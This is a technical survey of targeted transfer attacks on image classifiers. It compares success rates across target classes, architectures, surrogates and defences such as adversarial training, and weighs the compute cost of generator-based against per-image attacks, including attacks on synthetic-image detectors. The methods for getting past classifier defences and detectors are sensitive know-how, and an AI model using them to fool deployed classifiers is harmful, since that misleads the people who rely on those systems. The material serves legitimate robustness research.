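Xu and colleagues' top-five rates allow a rough check of whether other breeds often ranked above Labrador retriever. If they did, Labrador retriever should appear in the top five much more often than it comes first, and it does. It came first in about 36% of the cases in which it reached the top five, compared with 73% to 77% for the other four classes (the first column of the table divided by the second). But it also missed the top five 37% of the time, while the others missed it at most 13% of the time. Other breeds may sometimes have filled all five places, or the perturbation may have been weaker.

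The French bulldog result fits the same explanation. With four ResNets as surrogates, attacks in Naseer and colleagues' test had a success rate of 63% on the ordinary VGG-16 when the target was French bulldog, and at least 85% for every other target. More surrogates should help an attacker find features that networks share, but those features are of limited use for targeting one breed if several breeds have them.

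The remaining evidence is weaker. *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (2023), which attacks images by drawing a few black lines on them, reports anecdotally that when an attack misses its target, the classifier often predicts a similar class, such as barn spider instead of tarantula. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Samples Based on Non-semantic Feature Clusters Substitution* (2022), an attack that replaces an image's style succeeds more than 90% of the time when the target is frog or deer, but about 50% when it is dog or cat. The paper infers that styles shared with other classes make poor targets. Yet UnivIntruder reached 96.3% for cat and 90.1% for dog on CIFAR-10, so similarity to another class doesn't stop every attack.

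None of these studies varied the neighbouring classes while keeping the target fixed. A direct test would be to train a second victim model without the other dog breeds and attack it with the same "Labrador retriever" perturbation. Counting which labels the failed attacks received would take less work. If most were other breeds, that would support the explanation.

### Colour and texture

Xu and colleagues suggest a different reason for their hard classes, but don't test it. They think some classes depend on features that a perturbation can't easily imitate, such as colours or other low-frequency features (those that vary slowly across the image). This would fit rapeseed, the hardest of the six individual targets above, because photographs of rapeseed typically show bright yellow fields and a perturbation capped at 16 can't turn a whole photograph yellow.

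Their own results on CIFAR-100, a set of small images with 100 classes, count against a simple version of the idea. When the target class was "road", the attack succeeded only 15% to 27% of the time on five families of convolutional networks, but 87% and 93% of the time on two families of transformers. If no perturbation within the budget could imitate a road, the attack should have failed on all seven families. The difficulty seems to depend on which features each victim model uses to recognize a road.

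Classes with a distinctive fine texture might be easy targets, since small pixel changes can reproduce fine patterns. The best hint comes from an untargeted attack in *Almost for Free* (Warnecke and Rieck, 2026), which optimised a small image filter to make ResNet-50 misclassify photographs. With a root mean square change of about 8, 39.1% of the successful attacks produced the label "window screen", a fine mesh, and the next most common label accounted for 1.6%. An even spread would give each class about 0.1%.

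At a root mean square change of about 25, the most common labels were "swing" (20.1%) and "mountain bike" (10.4%), and none of the top five labels were in the top five at the lower strength. Because these counts only show which classes a particular filter tends to produce, they don't establish that "window screen" would be an easy target for an attack that starts from a gradient towards it.

The stylised VGG-16 was trained on images that had lost their original textures, so it provides some evidence of how much targeted attacks depend on texture. The success rate for fire truck fell from 91.5% on the ordinary network to 15.2% on this one, which suggests that its perturbation worked mostly through texture. The rate fell less for hippopotamus (94.9% to 68.7%) and goose (84.1% to 69.6%), so a class can be an easy target without relying on texture. Broccoli, golf balls and stone walls all have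 repeating surface patterns, yet their success rates were far apart.

### How the surrogate recognises the class

A perturbation made using only one surrogate can emphasise features that the victim hardly uses, as in the earlier snowmobile example. If this explanation is right, adding surrogates should help most when the original surrogate relied on unusual features.

Grey owl may be such a case. Its success rate on VGG-16 rose from 56.7% to 85.1% when Naseer and colleagues used four ResNets as surrogates instead of one, with the same target, source images and victim. This is closer to a controlled test than the evidence for the other explanations, but it shows only that the surrogate mattered. The researchers did not measure which owl features ResNet-50 and VGG-16 use, and most of the other targets also improved.

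### A theory of risk by source and target pair

In a 2026 paper, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define the targeted risk for source class $i$ and target class $j$ as the probability that a random image of class $i$ has an altered version within distance $\varepsilon$ that the classifier assigns to $j$. Averaging over all source classes gives the risk for one target, and averaging over all pairs gives an overall risk.

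Their theorem concerns images with $n$ pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which form a cube in $n$ dimensions. The classifier divides this cube into one region per class. Suppose every region has a volume of at least $V_0$, and the probability density of source class $i$ never exceeds $U_i$. Then an image of class $i$ lies within distance $\varepsilon + \varepsilon_0$ of the target region with probability at least

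$$1 - U_i\,e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{where}\quad \varepsilon_0 \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{\pi}\ln\frac{1}{V_0}}$$

The proof uses a property of high-dimensional cubes. If a region fills half the cube, extending it by a small distance in every direction covers almost the whole cube. A target region is usually much smaller than half, so the proof first extends it by $\varepsilon_0$ to fill half the cube. An untargeted attack doesn't need this extra distance, because the wrong classes together already fill more than half.

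With 1,000 regions of equal volume, $\varepsilon_0$ is about 1.5. Spread over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, that is a root mean square change of only about 1 on the scale of 0 to 255. For a target region a million times smaller, the root mean square change rises only to 1.7. If the theorem described real classifiers well, target classes would differ little in difficulty under a white-box attack.

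But the theorem depends on $U_i$ staying bounded as images get larger, and the paper's measurements contradict this. The volume of real image classes shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda n}$, with average values of $\lambda$ between 0.8 and 2.9 at the resolutions measured. The density must then be at least $e^{\lambda n}$, so the bound is useful only if $\pi$ times the mean squared change exceeds $\lambda$. Typical attacks have a mean squared change of 0.0001 or less, which is thousands of times too small, so the bound falls far below zero and guarantees nothing.

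Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore also tested the prediction with white-box attacks on three datasets at several resolutions. The table shows how many times larger the mean squared change had to be for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones to reach 90% success.

| Dataset | Average target, 64 pixels | Average target, 400 pixels | Hardest target, 64 pixels | Hardest target, 400 pixels |
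|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds (15 classes) | 3.8 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Food (30 classes) | 3.6 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| AI image generators (10 classes) | 3.5 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

As predicted, targeting a specific class required relatively less additional change to the image on two of the three datasets as resolution increased. At 400 pixels, however, the hardest target still required 1.4 to 1.7 times the mean squared change of the average target. No pair of source and target class was unreachable in practice, although the paper doesn't report results for individual pairs.

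Carlini and Wagner found a wider gap on ImageNet, where the hardest target required a perturbation 2.3 times as long as the average target did, or about 5 times the mean squared change. They chose the hardest of 100 sampled classes separately for each image, while Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues looked for the hardest class across a whole dataset. Part of the wider gap may therefore come from particular combinations of image and target.

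The theorem also doesn't cover transfer attacks, because it concerns whether an altered image with the target label exists near the source image, not whether an attacker can find one without access to the victim model. A class like Labrador retriever could be easy to reach in a white-box attack but very hard to reach with a perturbation made on another network.

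## How success varies with the architecture attacked

A targeted attack can succeed on most images against one victim model and almost never against another. The widest comparison is the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, who prepared most attacks on ResNet-50 and tested them on many victims. They used the 1,000 contest images with their assigned target classes, capped the perturbation at 16 and ran 300 steps.

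Apart from ResNet-50 itself, the undefended victims are three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). A convolutional network slides small filters across the image to find local patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to relate them to one another. The benchmark also has five defences:

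- AT is an adversarially trained classifier.
- HGD is a denoiser that cleans the image before classification.
- NRP is another network trained to remove perturbations.
- DiffPure adds noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and the perturbation together.
- RS, or randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label.

The table gives targeted success rates in per cent for four per-image attacks (the logit attack, CFM, Everywhere and L2T) and two class-specific generators (TTP and M3D).

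| Victim | Logit | CFM | Everywhere | L2T | TTP | M3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 22.8 | 54.2 | 64.2 | 80.5 | 71.8 | 89.2 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 16.7 | 62.9 | 72.7 | 88.6 | 52.4 | 79.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 19.4 | 46.9 | 44.5 | 79.4 | 32.8 | 59.0 |
| Visformer | 24.7 | 63.7 | 72.6 | 93.6 | 47.8 | 76.4 |
| Swin | 10.5 | 46.0 | 54.7 | 84.3 | 30.5 | 60.5 |
| PiT | 5.5 | 38.1 | 46.0 | 75.3 | 12.6 | 35.8 |
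| ViT | 2.4 | 21.6 | 23.0 | 41.5 | 8.0 | 32.5 |
| HGD | 32.6 | 54.2 | 56.3 | 86.8 | 57.8 | 80.2 |
| NRP | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| DiffPure | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| RS | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| AT | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

ViT was the hardest undefended victim for all six attacks, but transformers as a group are not clearly harder to attack than convolutional networks. Visformer, which combines convolutions with attention, was an easier victim than Inception-v3 every time.

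The defences differ even more. All six attacks succeeded more often against HGD than against the undefended Inception-v3, but none succeeded more than 0.4% of the time against AT or RS.

Which attack ranks higher can also depend on the victim model. TTP beats Everywhere by 8 points on VGG-16 but trails it by 33 on PiT. Most older results for TTP come from convolutional models, where it does best.

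### Where the benchmark's text and tables disagree

Wang and colleagues' table of input-transformation attacks does not support either of two claims they make, that attacks designed for targeted use generally outperform untargeted ones adapted to the task and that Everywhere is the best on nearly all models. L2T, an adapted untargeted attack, averaged 56.6% over all 13 models, including the surrogate, compared with 41.3% for Everywhere.

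The Everywhere attack is the best of the four purpose-built attacks in that table, which may be the intended claim. But those four average 20.7%, while the adapted attacks average 30.4% even without OPS, whose results are doubtful. The text doesn't discuss L2T's result.

OPS scored 36.3% on RS and 48.8% on NRP, but only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. Its rates on the defences are probably untargeted success rates. The paper doesn't explain them, and they contradict its statement that all the attacks have limited effect on defences. If OPS's true targeted rates on the five defences were near zero, its average would fall from 37.7% to about 19%.

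The results also only partly support the paper's conclusion that attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on logits. CFM, a feature attack, averaged 37.7%, but FFT (13.3%) and Po+Trip (11.6%), which the paper also classes as feature attacks, both scored below the logit attack (14.8%).

In Wang and colleagues' test, the generator-based attack TTP had a success rate of 71.1% on ResNet-50, slightly lower than on VGG-16, although ResNet-50 was supposed to be the surrogate. Naseer and colleagues reported a white-box success rate of 97.0% in their own test. Wang and colleagues may have used generators trained on older ResNet-50 weights, in which case their attack on ResNet-50 was not really white-box.

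### Good and bad surrogates

The benchmark mostly keeps the surrogate fixed, so it can't show how much the choice of surrogate matters. Zhao and colleagues tried every pairing of four networks. These are their success rates for the logit attack after 300 steps.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 72.5% | 62.7% | 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.7% | – | 38.7% | 7.6% |
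| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 13.2% | – | 0.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.9% | 5.3% | 3.7% | – |

ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are much better surrogates than VGG-16 and Inception-v3. Attacks also transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 far more often than in the other direction. Similarity between two networks is the same in both directions, so it can't fully explain transfer.

Naseer and colleagues found the same order with TTP, but smaller gaps. Against DenseNet-121, TTP succeeded 81.6% of the time with ResNet-50 as the source model and 45.8% with VGG-19. With a VGG source, a trained generator evidently succeeds much more often than the logit attack, though the two tests used different VGG networks and targets.

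The order may not hold for untargeted attacks. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), which appears to measure untargeted success, VGG-16 was the best of three surrogates, averaging 98.4%, compared with 92.4% for ResNet-152 and 89.9% for ResNet-50. The paper suggests that VGG's features are simpler and more generic. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested a different untargeted attack and found that the best surrogates were ConvNeXts, a newer convolutional design. It also found transformers harder to attack than convolutional networks.

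Inception-v3 was the hardest victim for all three other surrogates in Zhao and colleagues' test. They suggest that this is due to its heavily engineered design, which has filters of several sizes side by side and two extra outputs. However, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), ran the logit attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same cap and number of steps, and reached 43.6% on Inception-v3 and 40.0% on VGG-16. Because the architectures were the same in both tests, the design alone can't explain Zhao and colleagues' rate of 9.4% on Inception-v3. Springer and colleagues used different images and seem to have taken their victims from another software library, with different trained weights.

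### Skip connections, batch normalisation and size

ResNets and DenseNets, unlike VGG networks, have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past one or more layers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that skip connections make a network a better surrogate. Naseer and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer well between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 because both have skip connections.

The best evidence for the first idea comes from the skip gradient method, which gives more weight to the part of the surrogate's gradient that flows through the shortcuts. In Naseer and colleagues' comparison, it reached 25.9% success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, compared with 1.9% for plain PGD and 16.2% for an attack with random resizing. So the shortcuts seem to carry gradients that transfer better.

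The second idea has weaker support. Springer and colleagues attacked ResNet-50V2, a revised ResNet-50 that also has skip connections. Attacks made with the ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded on it only 15.3% of the time, much less often than on VGG-16. In Naseer and colleagues' results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TTP's success rate was only 3.5 percentage points lower on VGG-19 than on DenseNet-121.

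The effect of batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's features using their average and spread over a batch of images, is easier to test because VGG networks exist with and without it. Naseer and colleagues attacked both versions with TTP, using ResNets and DenseNets as surrogates. They succeeded more often against the versions with batch normalisation and concluded that it makes a network more vulnerable. But ResNets and DenseNets also use batch normalisation, so the difference may have arisen because surrogate and victim were more alike. Repeating the test with surrogates that lack batch normalisation would help to distinguish the two explanations.

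Within a family, attacks tend to transfer better between networks of similar size. Naseer and colleagues found that attacks from ResNet-152 transferred better to ResNet-50 than to ResNet-18, even though ResNet-18 is the weaker classifier. Attacks from small networks to large ones also did worse as the difference in size grew. A large difference can apparently cancel the advantage of belonging to the same family. TTP reached 80.6% from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, about the same as from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

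### Slightly robust surrogates

The networks in all these comparisons differ in several ways at once. Springer and colleagues instead kept the ResNet-50 architecture and varied only how much adversarial training the surrogate received. They took one validation image from each of the 1,000 classes and used each class as the target once.

Adversarial training limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread over a whole image, a limit of 0.1 is a root mean square change of only less than 0.07 on the scale of 0 to 255. The attacks used the usual cap of 16 on the same scale. The table gives success rates for the logit attack.

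| Victim | Ordinary surrogate | Trained with limit 0.1 | Trained with limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 22.9% | 52.5% | 47.2% |
| ResNet-50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The slightly robust surrogate raised success on every victim. Average success over the eight convolutional victims in the full test rose from 43.2% to 72.6%. The result for CLIP is the most surprising, because CLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels. It classifies an image by finding the class name whose text encoding best matches the image's encoding.

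How robust the surrogate should be depends on the victim's architecture. Convolutional victims were easiest to attack from the surrogate trained with a limit of 0.1, while ViT and CLIP were easier to attack from the one trained with a limit of 1. With the limit at 1, cross-entropy became more effective than the logit loss against most convolutional victims, but the logit loss remained better against ViT and CLIP.

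Springer and colleagues think an ordinary network relies partly on fragile features that few other networks share. Slight adversarial training removes some of this dependence, but too much makes the surrogate stop using features that ordinary victims still use. To test this, they took 9,900 pairs of images and altered one image in each pair until the surrogate's internal features for it resembled those for the other. They then checked whether the victim's features had also become similar, using the cosine, which is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction.

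On VGG-16, the average similarity was 0.33 with the ordinary surrogate, 0.53 with the one trained with a limit of 0.1 and 0.33 with a limit of 5. On ViT, the corresponding values were 0.07, 0.21 and 0.09. This matches the pattern of the success rates, which supports their explanation. It also suggests that architecture matters so much with ordinary surrogates because two undefended networks may agree on an image's label but use quite different features to reach it.

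### Several surrogates at once

Preparing an attack on several surrogate networks is another way to avoid depending on the features of one. This helps even when the surrogates are closely related. When Naseer and colleagues trained TTP on four VGG networks instead of VGG-19 alone, its success rate on DenseNet-121 rose from 45.8% to 71.4%. Training on a single ResNet-50 gave 81.6%, so one good surrogate can work better than several poor ones.

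Per-image attacks gain even more. Zhao and colleagues compared the logit attack with TTP, using either ResNet-50 or four ResNets.

| Cap and victim | Logit, one surrogate | Logit, four | TTP, one surrogate | TTP, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, DenseNet-121 | 75.9% | 99.4% | 79.6% | 92.9% |
| 16, VGG-16 | 72.5% | 97.7% | 78.6% | 89.6% |
| 8, DenseNet-121 | 44.5% | 92.6% | 37.5% | 63.2% |
| 8, VGG-16 | 46.8% | 87.0% | 46.7% | 66.2% |

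With four surrogates, the logit attack outperforms TTP in every comparison, and by more than 20 points when the perturbation cap is 8. Zhao and colleagues suggest that TTP gains less from additional surrogates because it already learns good features of the target class from one network by training on many images.

Adding surrogates doesn't help an attack that optimises poorly. Wang and colleagues also tested a plain ensemble attack, apparently with ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as its surrogates. It reached the target class on at most 0.9% of images for each of the four transformers, and on only 40.4% for VGG-16, even though VGG-16 was a surrogate. As an untargeted attack, the same method succeeded on 32% to 68% of images against the transformers. It seems to have used momentum but not random resizing, which improved targeted transfer more than any other addition in Zhao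 and colleagues' tests.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, increased the number of surrogates from 1 to 64. They attacked 100 contest images with a cap of 8 and 40 steps, and tested them on Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt networks that were not among the surrogates. The success rate roughly followed

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates, and $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of $T$ therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps only as much as going from one to two. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since a success rate can't exceed 100%.

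In these tests, $\alpha$ depended mainly on the victim's architecture, while $C$ also varied with the target class and the attack's settings. With few surrogates, results varied widely depending on which ones were drawn. The targets (cat, car, ship, deer and bird) are broader than ImageNet's classes, 59 of which are birds, so the success rates may not be comparable with those for single classes.

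Liu and colleagues found that the usual averaging of gradients stops working with this many surrogates, because the gradients of different networks increasingly cancel out until the average is close to zero and the attack stalls. They avoided this with an optimiser that favours directions the surrogates' gradients share.

An attacker can run only some of the surrogates at each step. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) changes which ones are used as the attack proceeds. In one of its tests, which seems to be untargeted, using all four surrogates at each step gave an average success rate of 45.2% in 5.4 minutes, while using two at a time gave 44.4% in 3.1 minutes.

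### What "adversarially trained" can mean

Liu and colleagues also report that adding surrogates raised success on adversarially trained victims by more than 20 points, and conclude that scale can break this defence. Wang and colleagues use "adversarially trained" for very different classifiers, so their near-zero success rates on AT do not necessarily contradict that result.

Liu and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained victims. One was trained on one-step attacks, and Kurakin and colleagues found that this method can leave a classifier almost defenceless against iterative attacks. The other used ensemble adversarial training, which adds one-step attacks prepared on other, fixed networks. Many transfer papers use Inception networks trained this way as their defended victims. These networks resist simple transferred attacks, but they were not designed to withstand strong white-box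 attacks.

The recent paper *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* labels two of its victim models as adversarially trained on ensembles. With four surrogates, its basic attack succeeded on 41.9% and 27.7% of images against these two models and on 29.9% against an undefended ViT, so one of the defended models was easier to fool than the ViT.

Stronger versions of adversarial training use attacks on the current network that are much harder to resist. Wang and colleagues' AT model was trained with a 2020 method that also attacks in a single step, but starts from a random point within the budget, which makes the training far more effective. The classifiers on RobustBench, the leaderboard described earlier, have to withstand AutoAttack with a cap of 4.

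Even weak adversarial training makes targeted transfer much harder. Naseer and colleagues attacked two ResNet-50 models, one trained against perturbations of at most 0.5 and the other against perturbations of at most 1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

| Victim's training cap | Attack cap | TTP, one surrogate | TTP, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| 1 | 16 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
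| 0.5 | 32 | 46.8% | 70.2% |
| 1 | 32 | 16.4% | 34.2% |

The victim model trained with a cap of 1 labelled 72.1% of unaltered images correctly, only four percentage points less than an ordinary ResNet-50, but it stopped nearly all the attacks at the usual cap of 16. Doubling the attack's budget restored much of its success.

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found a similar contrast with untargeted attacks and a cap of 4. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded 87.4% of the time against an undefended model but 2.2% of the time against a defence from 2020. They argue that researchers have tested several explanations of transfer only on undefended or weakly defended models, and that the conclusions may not hold for models with stronger defences.

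### Attacking defended victims from defended surrogates

Nearly all the low success rates on strongly defended victims come from attacks generated on undefended networks. Springer and colleagues also attacked five networks adversarially trained on perturbations with a Euclidean norm of up to 3. Targeted attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 failed on these networks, but success increased substantially as the surrogate became more robust. An attacker who suspects a defence can therefore do better by using a defended surrogate.

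Results from untargeted attacks are consistent with this. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), attacks generated on ordinary surrogates, with perturbations capped at 16, left adversarially trained victims with an average accuracy of 48.1%. Attacks generated on adversarially trained surrogates reduced average accuracy to 26.6% for ordinary victims and lower still for adversarially trained ones.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reports the largest test, which used nine untargeted attacks and 181 models. On ImageNet, with a cap of 4, the 17 defended victim models mislabelled 28.3% of images without any attack. The best attack using undefended surrogates raised this to 32.0%, and the best using a defended surrogate raised it to 36.5%.

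By one calculation, tests limited to undefended surrogates understate the damage to defended ImageNet models by a factor of 2.15. The absolute difference is modest, from about 3.7 to 7.9 percentage points of added error. On CIFAR-10, the factor is 3.73.

In this study, defended surrogates raised the error rate of undefended victims by only 5 to 8 points on average, compared with 33 points for undefended surrogates. Springer and colleagues did find gains from defended surrogates, but their best ones had only very light adversarial training, while Fenaux and colleagues chose theirs from RobustBench. The smaller cap on perturbation size may also matter, since strongly defended surrogates are designed to respond little to perturbations of that size.

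Fenaux and colleagues didn't test targeted attacks, and Wang and colleagues prepared their targeted attacks on undefended surrogates. The benchmark's rates of 0.2% on AT are therefore good evidence that attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 fail against this kind of model, but an attacker with a robust surrogate could probably achieve higher rates.

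## What class-specific and general attackers cost and achieve

An attacker's choice of approach depends on when each one needs computation, as well as on its success rate. A generator takes hours to train and then milliseconds per image, while a per-image attack needs no training but takes seconds for every image.

### The break-even point

Suppose an attacker trains $G$ generators at a cost of $T$ each and then spends $c$ on each of $N$ images. A per-image attack has no training cost but spends $s$ on each image. The total costs are

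$$\text{generators:}\quad GT + Nc \qquad\qquad \text{per-image attack:}\quad Ns$$

and they are equal when the number of images is

$$N^* = \frac{GT}{s - c}$$

With more images than this, the generators need less computation. A general attacker usually has $G = 1$, however many classes it targets. For class-specific attackers, $G$ is the number of target classes, so the break-even point rises with every new target. They save computation only if the average number of images per target exceeds $T/(s-c)$.

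In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to classifiers that sort images into "real" and "fake". They trained a generator against each of four such detectors and compared it with two per-image attacks, MIG and MuMoDIG. The break-even point ranged from 608 to 7,956 images. It was lowest for a detector on which MIG took 15.8 seconds per image and highest for one on which MIG took 0.37 seconds.

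Past the break-even point, the generator takes less compute, but it may still be less effective. Before any attack, the detectors caught 90% of fake images on average. When the images were crafted to fool a different detector, the detectors caught 68% of the generator's images, 46% of MIG's and 51% of MuMoDIG's.

### Counting gradient passes

Running times depend on hardware, so for ImageNet it is easier to count gradient passes. Each pass takes one image forward and backward through the surrogate. By the earlier count, Naseer and colleagues needed about 2 million passes to train each TTP generator, while a 300-step attack needs 300 per image. A trained generator no longer uses the surrogate, so $c = 0$ and the two methods break even at about 6,700 images per target.

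Han and colleagues trained MAN, a general attacker, for all 1,000 classes with about 9 million passes. That puts the break-even point at roughly 30,000 images in total, with any mix of targets. This is probably too low for a good general attacker, because MAN had little training per class and transferred poorly.

The table applies these figures to three of the test designs described earlier. All numbers are in millions of gradient passes.

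| Task | 300-step attack | One TTP generator per target | One general attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 targets, 49,950 images each | 150 | 20 | 9 |
| 8 targets, 1,000 images each | 2.4 | 16 | 9 |
| 1,000 images, each with a random target | 0.3 | 1,260 | 9 |

The TTP generators need less than a seventh of the per-image attack's computation in the first task, but about 4,200 times as much as that attack in the last. If each of the 1,000 targets is drawn at random, the targets cover about 632 different classes, each of which needs its own generator.

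The break-even point also depends on which per-image attack the attacker would otherwise use. Stopping the per-image attack after 100 steps raises the break-even point to 20,000 images per target. The Everywhere attack takes about 2,000 passes per image, so the break-even point falls to 1,000 images per target. Using four surrogates multiplies the passes for both approaches by four, so the break-even point stays the same.

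This count leaves out several kinds of computation, the largest of which is probably the generator's own forward and backward passes during training. Awad and colleagues found that MIG took 43 times as long per image on the slowest detector as on the fastest, but an epoch of generator training took only 1.7 times as long. So on the fastest detector, most of the training time must have been spent on something other than gradients through the detector, presumably on the generator itself.

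TTP also passes a million target-class images forward through the surrogate. An attacker could avoid nearly all of these passes by storing the outputs, since there are only 1,300 different images per class and TTP doesn't alter them. The count also excludes the work of collecting those images and any training runs that fail or are used only to tune the settings.

### Measured times and storage

Sun and colleagues report training times for four attacks on one RTX 4090 graphics card.

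| Attack | Target classes per generator | Hours to train one generator | Minutes per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 1 | 13.1 | 786 |
| C-GSP | 200 | 74 | 22 |
| GAKer | 200 | 132 | 40 |
| ESMA | 200 | 136 | 41 |

A general attacker for 200 classes therefore takes as long to train as six to ten TTP generators. For more than six to ten targets, sharing one generator saves time if it works well enough.

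Judging by these times, the pass count seems to understate the compute generators need. In 13.1 hours, an attacker could run the 300-step logit attack on about 15,700 images at the three seconds per image that Zhao and colleagues measured. That is more than twice the break-even point from the pass count. They used a much older card, so the difference would be larger on equal hardware.

The faster method for each task stays the same, though. For ten targets with 49,950 images each, ten TTP generators take about 130 hours and the logit attack takes 416. For the 1,000 images with random targets, the logit attack takes 50 minutes, while training 632 generators would take about 8,300 hours, or almost a year on one card.

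Sun and colleagues also state that GAKer needs only 1% of TTP's training time to cover all of ImageNet. In that comparison, the classes are divided into five batches of 200. C-GSP and ESMA are retrained for each batch, while GAKer is trained only on the first, and the other 800 classes count as unknown. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, GAKer's average success rate on seven victim models was 53.3% for known classes and 12.8% for unknown ones. Retraining GAKer for every batch would raise its training time to 5% of TTP's, the same as ESMA's.

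Once trained, generators are hundreds of times faster than the logit attack. Yang and colleagues measured 10 to 15 milliseconds per image for C-GSP and the class-specific CDA generators. The logit attack took 3.9 seconds per image with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 5.6 seconds with ResNet-152. At 15 milliseconds per image, a generator could process about 67 video frames per second.

Training time is a much better argument than storage for sharing a generator. Han and colleagues count 7.84 million parameters in a single class-specific generator, so a thousand of them have 7.84 billion. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 31 gigabytes, compared with 43 megabytes for the larger version of MAN, but 31 gigabytes still fits on an ordinary laptop.

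### Separate generators against a shared one

Yang and colleagues made the most direct comparison on ImageNet, attacking the 1,000 contest images towards eight target classes. They ran C-GSP with one generator for all eight classes, and CDA and TTP with eight generators each. The table gives average success rates on six undefended victims. Five are the same in both columns, and the sixth is whichever of the two surrogates the attack didn't use.

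| Attack | Generators | From Inception-v3 | From ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, 300 steps | 0 | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| CDA | 8 | 45.1% | 40.7% |
| TTP | 8 | 46.0% | – |
| C-GSP | 1 | 51.1% | 47.0% |

The shared generator, C-GSP, beat the separate CDA generators by about six points with either surrogate, even though CDA did slightly better on the surrogates themselves. C-GSP also limits its perturbation with tanh instead of clipping and blurs it during training. Yang and colleagues attribute its advantage mainly to these two changes, which a class-specific generator could also use, so the result doesn't show that sharing helps.

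The blur probably also explains a much larger gap between C-GSP and CDA on three victim models with ensemble adversarial training, a fairly weak defence. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, C-GSP averaged 36.4% on these models, while CDA averaged 1.6%, or 5.1% when Yang and colleagues blurred its perturbations after training.

C-GSP's lead over TTP also varied by victim model. It was 11 points on Inception-ResNet-v2 and 9 on VGG-16, but only 1.5 to 4 on the other four. Yang and colleagues call the two methods comparably effective and stress that C-GSP needs one generator instead of eight.

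It's unclear whether separate generators would have done better than C-GSP's lower average of 29.1% across all 1,000 classes. Both the targets and the number of classes per generator changed in that test, and Yang and colleagues didn't run any class-specific generators because they would have had to train 1,000.

Sun and colleagues compared shared and separate generators on ten classes drawn at random from their 200. They trained ten TTP generators for each surrogate and used a single GAKer generator trained on all 200 classes. They report nearly equal training times, 131 hours for the ten TTP generators and 132 hours for the GAKer generator. The averages below are over seven victims and exclude the surrogate.

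| Surrogate | Ten TTP generators | One GAKer generator |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 52.9% | 60.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 60.1% | 54.6% |
| VGG-19 | 28.2% | 15.8% |

For these ten classes, the better choice between GAKer and TTP depends on the surrogate. But for the same training time, GAKer also covers another 190 classes, so an attacker who might need some of them has a good reason to accept a somewhat lower success rate. The two methods differ in their losses and generator designs, so this test can't isolate the effect of sharing one generator across classes.

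### The same network trained for one class and for many

To measure how much performance an attacker loses by covering many target classes, a study must train the same network as both a class-specific and a general attacker and test both on the same targets. Published comparisons approximate this, some more closely than others.

| Attack and data | Classes | Change in success with one class | Other differences |
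|---|---|---|---|
| MAN (scaling version), CIFAR-10 | 10 or 1 | −6 points | None in targets or number of steps |
| MAN, ImageNet | 1,000 or 1 | −4 to +28 points | Different targets, over 400 times as much training for the single class |
| CGNC, ImageNet | 8 or 1 | +10 to +17 points | Extra training for the single class, with masking |
| Dual-Flow, ImageNet | 8 or 1 | +2 to +3 points | Extra training for the single class |

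The shared generator did better in the CIFAR-10 test, the only test that holds the number of training steps and the target class fixed. That test has ten classes and a single target, so it is weak evidence about a generator for 1,000 classes.

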